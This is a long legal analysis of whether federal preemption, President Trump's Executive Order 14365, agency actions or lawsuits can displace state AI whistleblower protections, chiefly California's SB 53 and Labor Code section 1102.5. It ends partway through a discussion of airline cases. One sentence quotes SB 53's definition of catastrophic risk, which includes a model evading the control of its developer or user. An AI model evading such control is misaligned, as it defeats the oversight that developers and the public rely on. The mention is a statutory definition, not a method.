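# Whether Federal Preemption or Executive Action Can Override State AI Whistleblower Laws

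## What state laws protect and how federal law can displace them

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report danger or wrongdoing. Both Congress and state legislatures pass them. On September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one for the AI industry as part of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes SB 53 as the first state law aimed specifically at advanced AI systems. On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directs the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Whether that order or any other federal action can remove a worker's protection depends on which state law the worker relies on and what kind of federal action conflicts with it.

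SB 53's whistleblower provisions gained momentum partly from a scandal at OpenAI. In May 2024, Tran recounts, the company drew criticism for pressing departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, even based on facts already public. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later told a Senate committee that anyone who refused to sign risked losing all their equity. California's existing whistleblower law only partly protected people in that position.

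### California's two protections

That older law is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI* (2025), its comments on an expert group's draft, reminded the state that the section already applied to employees of AI companies. An employer may not retaliate against an employee who reports information with reasonable cause to believe that it discloses a violation of law. The code text, which FindLaw reproduces, expressly covers violations of state and federal statutes and of local, state and federal rules. A worker who reports that a lab broke a federal export rule therefore has the same protection as one who reports a breach of California law.

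An employee can report to a public agency, including the police, or to a manager or a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The section also protects testimony to a public body and a refusal to take part in an illegal act. An employer that retaliates owes each affected employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide to California employment law, also lists damages and attorney's fees as remedies. Anyone filing a complaint with the state's Labor Commissioner has one year to do so, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

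Section 1102.5 has two gaps for AI workers. It does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, and much of what a safety researcher knows is arguably a trade secret. The report must also concern a violation of law, and a lab could train a model capable of helping someone make a pathogen without breaking any law, depending on what else it did.

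California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) filled part of that gap by adding section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. The section binds "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects a "covered employee" who reports a breach of SB 53's transparency rules or "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve anything illegal, and section 1107.1 has no trade-secret exception of its own.

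SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Lawful federal government activity is excluded. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, objects that the definition would not cover a threat to 49 people or a cyberattack of any size directed by a human, and might not cover hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents.

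Some critics go further and read the law as protecting most reports only after someone has been hurt. The San Francisco Public Press took that view, arguing that three of the four "critical safety incidents" in the act require harm to have occurred. This appears to be a misreading, because the list of incidents determines which employees are covered, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. Those employees may report a danger well before it injures anyone, and they need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof that a disaster will happen.

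The more serious uncertainty is who is covered. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading could include anyone at a lab who works on information security, since theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make a trained model work) can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might cover only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risk. Neither reading covers contractors, and neither does section 1102.5. Early drafts of SB 53 covered them, but amendments in early September 2025 removed them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the change to the San Francisco Public Press as a balance between public safety and companies' fears for their trade secrets. Excluding contractors is a significant drawback, because labs often hire them to attack a model to find its flaws. The Institute suggests that a contractor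 who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. Other parts of the act largely settle that it means California's, since they require the Attorney General to report every year to the state legislature on what covered employees have disclosed. Luskin also questions whether a member of Congress is "a federal authority", which is harder to resolve. Section 1107.1 does not explicitly protect disclosures to the press.

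Large frontier developers, defined in the act as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. They must update the whistleblower monthly and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. The Institute for Law & AI has pointed out that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this process, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports in good faith on thin evidence, and whose identity then leaks, might therefore have no claim under section 1107.1.

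The rules of proof favor employees who sue. Once an employee shows that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal, and can award attorney's fees. The section also bans contracts that prevent protected reports, which targets the kind of agreement OpenAI had used.

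The monetary remedies are less clear. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, tells employers that covered employees may pursue damages, but section 1107.1 never mentions damages, as Luskin complains. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million apply to failures such as not reporting an incident, not to retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI treats the older $10,000 penalty as the one that applies, and calls it meager for companies of this size. That penalty is written for violations of section 1102.5, so a worker punished for reporting a danger that broke no law might not be able to claim it. Luskin points to another remedy, the judge-made claim for wrongful discharge, which California courts allow when a firing violates public policy.

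Because SB 53 is a state statute, section 1102.5 protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a violation of it, such as a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If federal law preempted SB 53's transparency duties, workers would therefore have fewer violations to report under section 1102.5, but reports of federal violations would still be protected. The part of section 1107.1 that deals with catastrophic danger does not depend on those duties, so federal law would have to preempt the whistleblower clause itself to remove that protection.

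The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no whistleblower clause, and New York relies on its general whistleblower law instead. The Illinois General Assembly included a clause in SB 315 (*Public Act 0538*), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act follows California's text closely and also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith. Connecticut's SB 5 also uses the California template, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

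### Preemption

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes the Constitution, valid federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". State judges must follow them over any contrary state law. This displacement of state law is called preemption. Federal regulations can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue them.

In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it displaces state law. The federal law on employee benefits, for example, supersedes state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan. It also has a savings clause, a provision that preserves state law or existing remedies, which covers state regulation of insurance. Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require more. A federal ceiling would displace stricter state rules as well.

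Even when a federal statute doesn't expressly preempt state law, courts may infer preemption, as *Arizona v. United States* (2012) shows in two ways. Arizona had made it a state crime to break federal registration rules for foreigners. The Supreme Court struck down that provision because Congress had occupied the whole field of registration, leaving no room even for matching state rules. Arizona had also made it a crime for unauthorized immigrants to seek work. The Court found that this provision conflicted with federal law because it was an obstacle to Congress's decision to penalize employers rather than workers. State and federal law also conflict when nobody could obey both, but a federal law requiring a company to fire its whistleblowers is hard to imagine. A federal secrecy rule covering classified work probably comes closest.

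Courts start with a presumption against preemption. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), the Supreme Court assumed that Congress does not displace the states' historic police powers, their general authority over health, safety and welfare, unless that is its "clear and manifest purpose". States have traditionally used those powers to regulate employment. In *De Canas v. Bica* (1976), a case about another section of California's Labor Code, the Court recognized the states' broad authority to regulate employment to protect workers, and refused to hold that federal immigration law prevented California from legislating on the subject.

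How much this presumption helps an AI whistleblower is less certain. It did not save Arizona's employment provision, and in *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Court declined to apply it to state rules for oil tankers, an area with a long history of significant federal presence. Section 1102.5 is plainly employment law. Section 1107.1 also regulates how employers treat workers, but only at companies that build frontier models, so an opponent could describe it as AI regulation placed in the Labor Code. California would have the stronger argument, because the section forbids retaliation and does not restrict how companies build models. Still, these cases concerned other subjects, so applying them to section 1107.1 is an inference.

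The presumption has also weakened where Congress expressly preempts state law. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), a dispute over the debts of public utilities, the Court declined to apply any presumption to an express preemption clause and looked to its plain wording. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about how far that ruling goes. In cases about hip implants, the Third Circuit kept the presumption for traditional state subjects in *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, followed the newer rule in *Connell v. Lima Corporate* (2021). A state can therefore expect more help from the presumption when a federal statute has no preemption clause than when it has one.

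Under section 5 of California's SB 53, the act does not apply where federal law preempts it, which adds little to the Supremacy Clause. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. This second exception could matter more, because a defense contract with strict confidentiality terms might narrow section 1107.1 even without preemption. But the act is severable, so if a court strikes down one provision, the rest can stand. A separate clause, which does not cover the whistleblower section, lets developers satisfy California's incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard. Tran calls this arrangement "cooperative AI federalism".

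People who write about the federal threat to state AI laws tend to conflate several threats. A president can act through orders and agencies, but an executive order needs authority from a statute or the Constitution before it can displace state law. A challenger can also contest a state law in court under the Constitution, without relying on a federal statute. One ground is the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that the Constitution limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce. An employer facing a retaliation claim might argue instead that Congress impliedly left the states no room when it passed whistleblower statutes for other industries and other kinds of wrongdoing. Congress could also pass a new act that expressly preempts state AI laws. The dispute would then be over the act's wording, specifically whether a ban on state regulation of AI covers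 a rule about firing people, and whether an exemption for generally applicable laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI, would protect section 1102.5 but not section 1107.1.

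## What the president, agencies and federal lawsuits can do without Congress

President Trump's December 2025 order, Executive Order 14365, does not displace any state law. It instructs federal officials, who must then find their own legal grounds for acting. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the order does not purport to preempt state AI laws. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) wrote that these laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes. Another firm, Proskauer, saw no immediate effect on existing AI laws in *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*. A California lab that fires a whistleblower therefore can't use the order as a defense.

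### Why an order cannot preempt state law

The Supremacy Clause does not make a president's policy supreme over state law. The Supreme Court applied that principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States broke a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican nationals after their arrest that they could contact their consulate, and that their convictions needed review. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply with the ruling, but Texas law barred Medellín from challenging his conviction a second time. The Supreme Court held that neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution allowed Bush to set aside the state's procedural rules. Trump's order has far weaker support than Bush's directive because it rests on a preference for light regulation that Congress has not enacted,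 rather than on an international obligation.

*Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) undercuts the related argument that state law must yield when it interferes with federal enforcement priorities. Kansas had convicted three unauthorized immigrants of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they started jobs. The Court upheld the convictions because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers". The case was about criminal law, but the same reasoning seems to apply to White House preferences about AI regulation.

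The best precedent for the president is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which executive policy displaced a California statute. California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. President Bill Clinton meanwhile agreed with Germany on a foundation to pay such claims, and his administration promised to urge states to leave them to the foundation. Although the agreement did not expressly preempt state law, the Supreme Court struck down the California statute, by five votes to four, because it interfered with the president's foreign policy.

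The administration could argue that *Garamendi* applies to AI. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy", and SB 53, like the insurance statute, requires companies to disclose information. But Trump's order is purely domestic, whereas Clinton had an agreement with a foreign government. In *Medellín*, the Court also confined *Garamendi* and similar cases to executive agreements that settle civil claims against foreign governments or nationals, a practice Congress had long accepted.

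An international agreement on AI might give a president a better argument against state transparency rules, but it would probably do little against a rule on firing workers. In a footnote, the *Garamendi* majority suggested requiring a clearer conflict with foreign policy when the state's concern is more traditional and important, and employment is among the most traditional state concerns.

### The Justice Department's lawsuits

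Because the order has no preemptive force, the administration needs courts to strike down state laws. Section 3 of the order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The task force could argue that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are "otherwise unlawful". Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

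The federal government can sue a state over preemption, as it did in *Arizona v. United States*. But a conflict with White House policy is not a legal ground for challenging a state law, and the task force has few federal AI regulations to rely on. Bullock adds that any company facing large costs under a state law could already have sued without the government's help if federal rules plausibly preempted that law. In December 2025, he knew of no such suit against the most prominent state AI laws.

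The Justice Department went to court on April 24, 2026, when it joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's 2024 law on "algorithmic discrimination". *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver et al., 2026) explains that the department invoked the Equal Protection Clause, arguing that the law both compelled developers to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics and allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity. This argument is not one of the two grounds that the order spells out, and it has no obvious use against a whistleblower clause, which sorts employees by their job duties and not by race or sex.

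No court ruled on the theory. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause because legislators might replace the law before it took effect on June 30. On April 27, a magistrate judge agreed to suspend enforcement until after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). xAI would have 28 days after Colorado adopted new legislation or rules to make that request or amend its complaint (HR Dive, 2026). Colorado rewrote the law in May. The lawsuit may have hastened the rewrite, but Governor Jared Polis was already a critic of the original law, which he had signed.

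The Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (June 2026) reported that the White House had given no indication that it would go to court against a state's AI law. That is accurate only if joining xAI's case doesn't count as going to court. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53.

In mid-November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office's announcement of the suit, alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A company sued by a state or an employee can raise preemption as a defense, so the first ruling on a state AI law could come from a case that the task force had no part in.

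### The commerce clause argument

The order's commerce clause theory relies on the dormant commerce clause, which courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. For laws that don't discriminate against out-of-state businesses, the usual test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a law that affects interstate commerce only incidentally is valid unless the burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The Supreme Court in that case struck down Arizona's order requiring a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state before shipping them, which was partly meant to protect the reputation of Arizona's growers.

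In September 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that some state AI laws impose such a burden. According to Bullock, the firm believes proposals such as New York's RAISE Act are unlikely to deliver the safety benefits that supposedly justify them. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment and that New York's legislature made a different one. He also notes that the *Pike* Court distinguished Arizona's rule from safety legislation, where it said the propriety of local regulation "has long been recognized".

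Bullock's main authority is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the cost of changing farms fell outside California. The Supreme Court nevertheless rejected the producers' challenge and refused to adopt a nearly automatic rule against state laws that in practice control business conduct in other states. The ruling weakens the order's claim that state AI laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders", since a law can have large effects in other states and still be constitutional.

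Bullock takes *Ross* to mean that state laws are generally safe unless they purposefully discriminate against out-of-state economic interests. This slightly overstates how much the Court settled. Across several opinions, six justices left *Pike* balancing available for laws that do not discriminate, and four of the six would have let the pork producers continue their case. In November, Bullock (2025) called the commerce clause argument "legally meritless" in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, but he softened this to "legally dubious" in his December analysis. "Dubious" seems right to me for a *Pike* claim after *Ross*, because a challenger would probably lose but a court would still have to consider the burden on interstate commerce.

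That debate is about safety and transparency rules, so applying it to section 1107.1 is an inference, but California's position looks stronger there. The section binds developers wherever they have their headquarters, and several of the largest are Californian. It doesn't require a company to change a model it sells in other states, and a company can follow California's rule for its California staff and another state's rule elsewhere. It requires only that developers not punish people for protected reports and that the largest developers run a reporting channel. A challenge would be stronger if the whistleblower worked outside California. Even then, California courts generally presume that state statutes don't apply to conduct elsewhere, so a judge might dismiss the whistleblower's claim without reaching the constitutional question.

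### The Commerce list and federal grants

Section 4 of the order gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. The list would identify laws for the task force to challenge and determine which states could lose federal funding, but it would not itself invalidate any law.

SB 53 might well be on it. The draft order that leaked in November 2025 criticized SB 53 by name and mocked the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. The signed order mentions neither the law nor the suspicion. Bullock concluded that this change made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target SB 53.

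At a minimum, Commerce must list laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. A ban on retaliation does neither, but Commerce could list SB 53 as a whole because of its transparency rules, which would include its whistleblower clause. The order never defines a "State AI law", but section 1102.5 would be an odd law to count as one because it covers every industry.

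*Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported on April 24 that the Commerce Department had missed its deadline to publish the list, and there is no clear sign that the department has published it since.

Part of the money at stake comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion. Section 5 of the order told Commerce to make states with listed laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for "non-deployment" funds, the money left over for uses other than building networks. Bullock puts these funds at more than $21 billion. He considers section 5 the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, because a state might drop even a valid law to keep its grant.

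The order cites the BEAD statute as authority and asserts that a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband deployment. Bullock finds this implausible because a transparency rule for AI companies has almost no effect on laying cable. Congress set a formula for distributing the money, and he says nothing in the statute appears to let Commerce withhold it for unrelated goals. States could also argue that the condition is coercive and violates the Constitution's Spending Clause. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island accepted statutory and Spending Clause arguments against the Transportation Department's attempt to condition grants on help with immigration enforcement.

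States would have a harder time with BEAD, though. The statute exempts BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which the Rhode Island court found the immigration conditions arbitrary. It also requires courts to uphold the agency's decisions in suits under the statute unless there was corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that standard by arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority altogether, but courts rarely accept such arguments. Bullock concludes that nobody knows who would win.

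Under section 5, every agency must also consider similar conditions on discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that states and local governments receive each year. A state with an offending law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law during the grant period. California could agree not to enforce section 1107.1, but the section would remain in force, and an employee could still sue the developer. This is an inference from the two texts, and a broadly worded agreement could cause disputes.

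The administration has been slow to use these powers. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) describes a September notice in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, invited new proposals for building networks and left other uses to later guidance. The article mentions no condition about AI laws. A bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the guidance on other uses at the end of September, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

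California's experience suggests that funding conditions can have some force even against a rich state. During an earlier fight over BEAD money, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry predicted that wealthy progressive states could "afford to take a pass" and keep enforcing their technology laws. In November 2026, California accepted $1.4 billion for broadband deployment, over the objections of consumer advocates who feared that the conditions would nullify its net neutrality law. Neenan (2026) reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state still wants to enforce that law. The dispute is about telecom rules, not AI, but the program and the kind of leverage are the same.

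### The FCC's disclosure standard

Section 6 of the order asks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC would need authority from Congress to do this, and section 6 cites no statute. The most likely source of that authority is the Communications Act. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr had said that the agency was "taking a look" at whether the act gave it authority over AI.

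Even people who want preemption doubt that the Communications Act gives the FCC the power to preempt state AI laws. Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock describes as a staunch supporter of preemption, concluded from the precedents that the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, largely agrees. The act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't one. Courts would also give the FCC less leeway than they once did, because the Supreme Court no longer defers to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes and now expects clear authorization from Congress for decisions of major economic or political significance.

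The FCC has 90 days from the publication of the Commerce list to start its proceeding, so the delay at Commerce has held up this part of the order too. A valid FCC standard could displace SB 53's transparency duties, but one limited to reporting and disclosure by companies would leave the ban on retaliation in place. It would also create new federal duties, and section 1102.5 would protect California employees who reported that their employer had violated them.

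### The FTC's deception theory

Section 7 of the order required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices, in section 5 of the FTC Act, preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC missed the March deadline but published a proposed statement in July 2026, after a 2–0 vote.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the FTC's reasoning. AI companies lead users to expect that a model will try to answer accurately and do what they ask, so a company that secretly steers the model toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, deceives them. In the FTC's view, compliance with state law is no excuse, and a state law that requires such deception conflicts with the FTC Act. The FTC (2026) accepts that the act does not expressly preempt state law, but argues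 in its announcement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

The claim that state laws require deception is the weak part of the argument. Bullock, writing before the proposal, pointed out that Colorado's original law prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful, and that a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them how its model behaves. He found no case in which the FTC had used the ban to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. A policy statement also generally can't preempt state law by itself, though a company could cite it in court. The digital rights groups Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) (2026) and Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) (2026) told the FTC that it lacked authority to preempt state AI laws in this way.

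Arnold & Porter says that even if a state law doesn't require deception, the FTC could argue that the law makes deception more likely and so obstructs the purpose of the federal act. The firm also notes that state transparency and risk-management laws can arguably coexist with truthful disclosures to users.

Neither version of the theory threatens whistleblower protections, because a rule about firing employees does not change a model's answers. The theory might even help some whistleblowers. If secretly distorting a model's answers violates the FTC Act, section 1102.5 protects a California employee who reports it with reasonable cause, because the section covers reports of federal violations. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final statement by early December 2026.

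### Pressure on state legislatures

The administration has had its clearest effect on whistleblower protections without using any of these legal tools. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. The bill would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans and protected employees who report safety concerns, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026). The law firm Mintz (2026) also notes the whistleblower protections and adds that a House committee had approved the bill unanimously.

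On February 12, 2026, the White House sent the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Its one substantive sentence calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, and the memo gives no legal reason. The Utah House then set the bill aside and never held a final vote, Utah Public Radio (2026) reported. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the legislation. Other objections may have contributed, but the timing and Schultz's comment suggest that the memo influenced the House's decision.

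The Utah bill failed despite its focus on children, although the order tells officials not to propose preempting state child safety laws in their recommendations to Congress. Axios' *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) describes White House officials also pressing lawmakers in Republican states besides Utah to change AI bills.

This kind of pressure is limited and works best on bills that have not passed, in states whose leaders want to stay on good terms with the president. Illinois legislators approved SB 315, which includes a whistleblower clause, almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that Illinois is "pretty independent."

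## How existing federal whistleblower laws coexist with state law

A lab that fires a whistleblower could also argue that federal whistleblower laws leave no room for state ones. Courts have usually rejected that argument. Employers have succeeded more often when a federal statute expressly displaced state law in broad terms or gave them an explicit right to dismiss people.

No single federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railroad safety and food processing. AI has no such law, although Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. An AI worker who wants to bring a federal claim usually has to fit it into a law that Congress wrote for something else, most likely one on securities fraud.

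### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud, certain other kinds of fraud, or a violation of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. The act's savings clause, 18 U.S.C. 1514A(d), provides that nothing in the section shall "diminish the rights, privileges, or remedies of any employee" under federal or state law.

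The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has almost the same clause, at 15 U.S.C. 78u-6(h)(3), but it preserves the rights of "any whistleblower". Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has given the SEC information about a securities violation, so an employee who tells only a manager has no claim under the act.

Suppose an engineer at a publicly traded AI company in California tells her manager that the company is misleading investors about a model's safety tests, and the company fires her. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she has 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She can win her job back, along with back pay, interest and legal costs.

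Her report also disclosed a suspected violation of federal law, so section 1102.5 protects her too. If she had gone to the SEC before the company fired her, she could also sue under Dodd-Frank, which doubles the back pay and gives her at least three years to file. If she was a covered employee reporting a catastrophic danger, she might have a fourth claim under section 1107.1.

A court wouldn't normally make the company pay the same lost wages twice, but the overlap still helps her because missing the deadline for one claim doesn't necessarily end the others. Some claims may also go to court and others to arbitration. Sarbanes-Oxley voids agreements that would force her to arbitrate a dispute under that act, but an arbitration agreement might still keep her state claim out of court.

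Many AI workers have no Sarbanes-Oxley claim to combine with a state one. Broad-Cavanagh, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* (2024), points out that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't cover private companies such as OpenAI. Broad-Cavanagh adds that even at a public company, a concern about AI development may not qualify unless it involves fraud, such as misrepresenting a model's safety to investors. Dodd-Frank bans retaliation by any "employer", publicly traded or not, but the worker must have reported a securities violation to the SEC. A safety researcher who is worried about a dangerous model, rather than misled investors, may have only state law to rely on.

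### *English v. General Electric*

Congress explicitly addressed state law in both of those acts. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court considered a whistleblower law that had no clause about state law.

Vera English was a laboratory technician at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. In February 1984, she complained to managers and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about safety violations, including her coworkers' failure to clean up radioactive spills. Frustrated that GE had not addressed her concerns, she deliberately left uranium contamination on a table and outlined the spots with red tape. A few days later, she showed her supervisor that they were still there. GE accused her of knowingly failing to clean up contamination, moved her to other work and ended her employment that July.

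Section 210 of the Energy Reorganization Act gave nuclear workers a federal remedy for retaliation, but only if they complained to the Labor Department within 30 days. An administrative law judge found that GE had broken the law, but the Secretary of Labor dismissed English's complaint because she had filed it too late.

She then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She alleged that GE had removed her from the laboratory under guard, mocked her as paranoid and isolated her from coworkers, even at lunch. The lower courts dismissed the claim as preempted.

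GE's broadest argument relied on a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that the federal government occupied the field of nuclear safety, apart from limited powers it had ceded to the states. GE argued that section 210 was an integral part of that field. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for a unanimous Court, disagreed. He noted that under GE's theory, a state could not even prosecute an employer that hired thugs to assault a whistleblower at work. He considered section 210 mainly a law to protect employees, and observed that Congress had put the Labor Department, not the NRC, in charge of it.

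English had argued that the preempted field covered only state laws with a safety purpose. The Court rejected that too, because a state law with another purpose can still fall within the field if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiological safety. Blackmun conceded that making retaliation more expensive might lead a company to change its safety policies, but found this effect too weak. The Court had already allowed punitive damages under state law over an escape of plutonium, which would influence safety decisions far more than a suit over the treatment of an employee.

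GE also argued that the state claim conflicted with three details of section 210:

- **Deliberate violations.** The section denies its protection to employees who deliberately break safety rules. Blackmun replied that this limits only the federal remedy, and that the administrative law judge had found no deliberate violation by English.
- **Punitive damages.** The section doesn't generally provide them, but state law can ordinarily impose more liability than federal law does.
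- **Deadlines.** GE feared that workers with a slower state remedy would skip the federal process, leaving regulators unaware of safety problems. Blackmun saw some force in this but called it too speculative, since many employers retaliate precisely because a worker has already gone to regulators.

The Court's general rule was that "the mere existence of a federal regulatory or enforcement scheme" does not ordinarily imply preemption of state remedies. If Congress created a federal claim for AI whistleblowers without a savings clause, an employer arguing preemption would therefore need to identify a more specific conflict between the statute and state law. The federal government also filed a brief supporting English, and an AI worker might not have that support today.

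In 1992, Congress wrote this result into the nuclear statute by adding a clause that preserves workers' rights under state law. It also extended the filing deadline to 180 days, which would have been long enough for English. Two years earlier, in *Masters v. Daniel International* (1990), the Tenth Circuit had agreed that federal law did not preempt a state claim for retaliatory discharge, but it rejected the claim because the federal remedy was adequate. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act* (1992), a set of staff notes on the changes, says the new clause "arguably overrides" that decision. Without similar wording in an AI statute, a worker could face the same problem in a state whose courts allow the judge-made claim for wrongful discharge only when no other remedy is adequate.

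### Airlines and banks

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 posed a harder problem for whistleblowers because its express preemption clause bars states from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". Federal appeals courts disagreed for 15 years about whether that clause covers state laws against firing whistleblowers.

The Eighth Circuit decided first, in *Botz v. Omni Air International* (2002). Anna Botz, a flight attendant, refused to work a round trip from Alaska to Japan because she believed it would exceed the federal limit on her hours. The airline fired her, and she sued under Minnesota's whistleblower statute, which protected both her refusal and her reports. The court held that the right to refuse affected the airline's service, because federal rules set a minimum number of attendants and one refusal could force the airline to cancel a flight.

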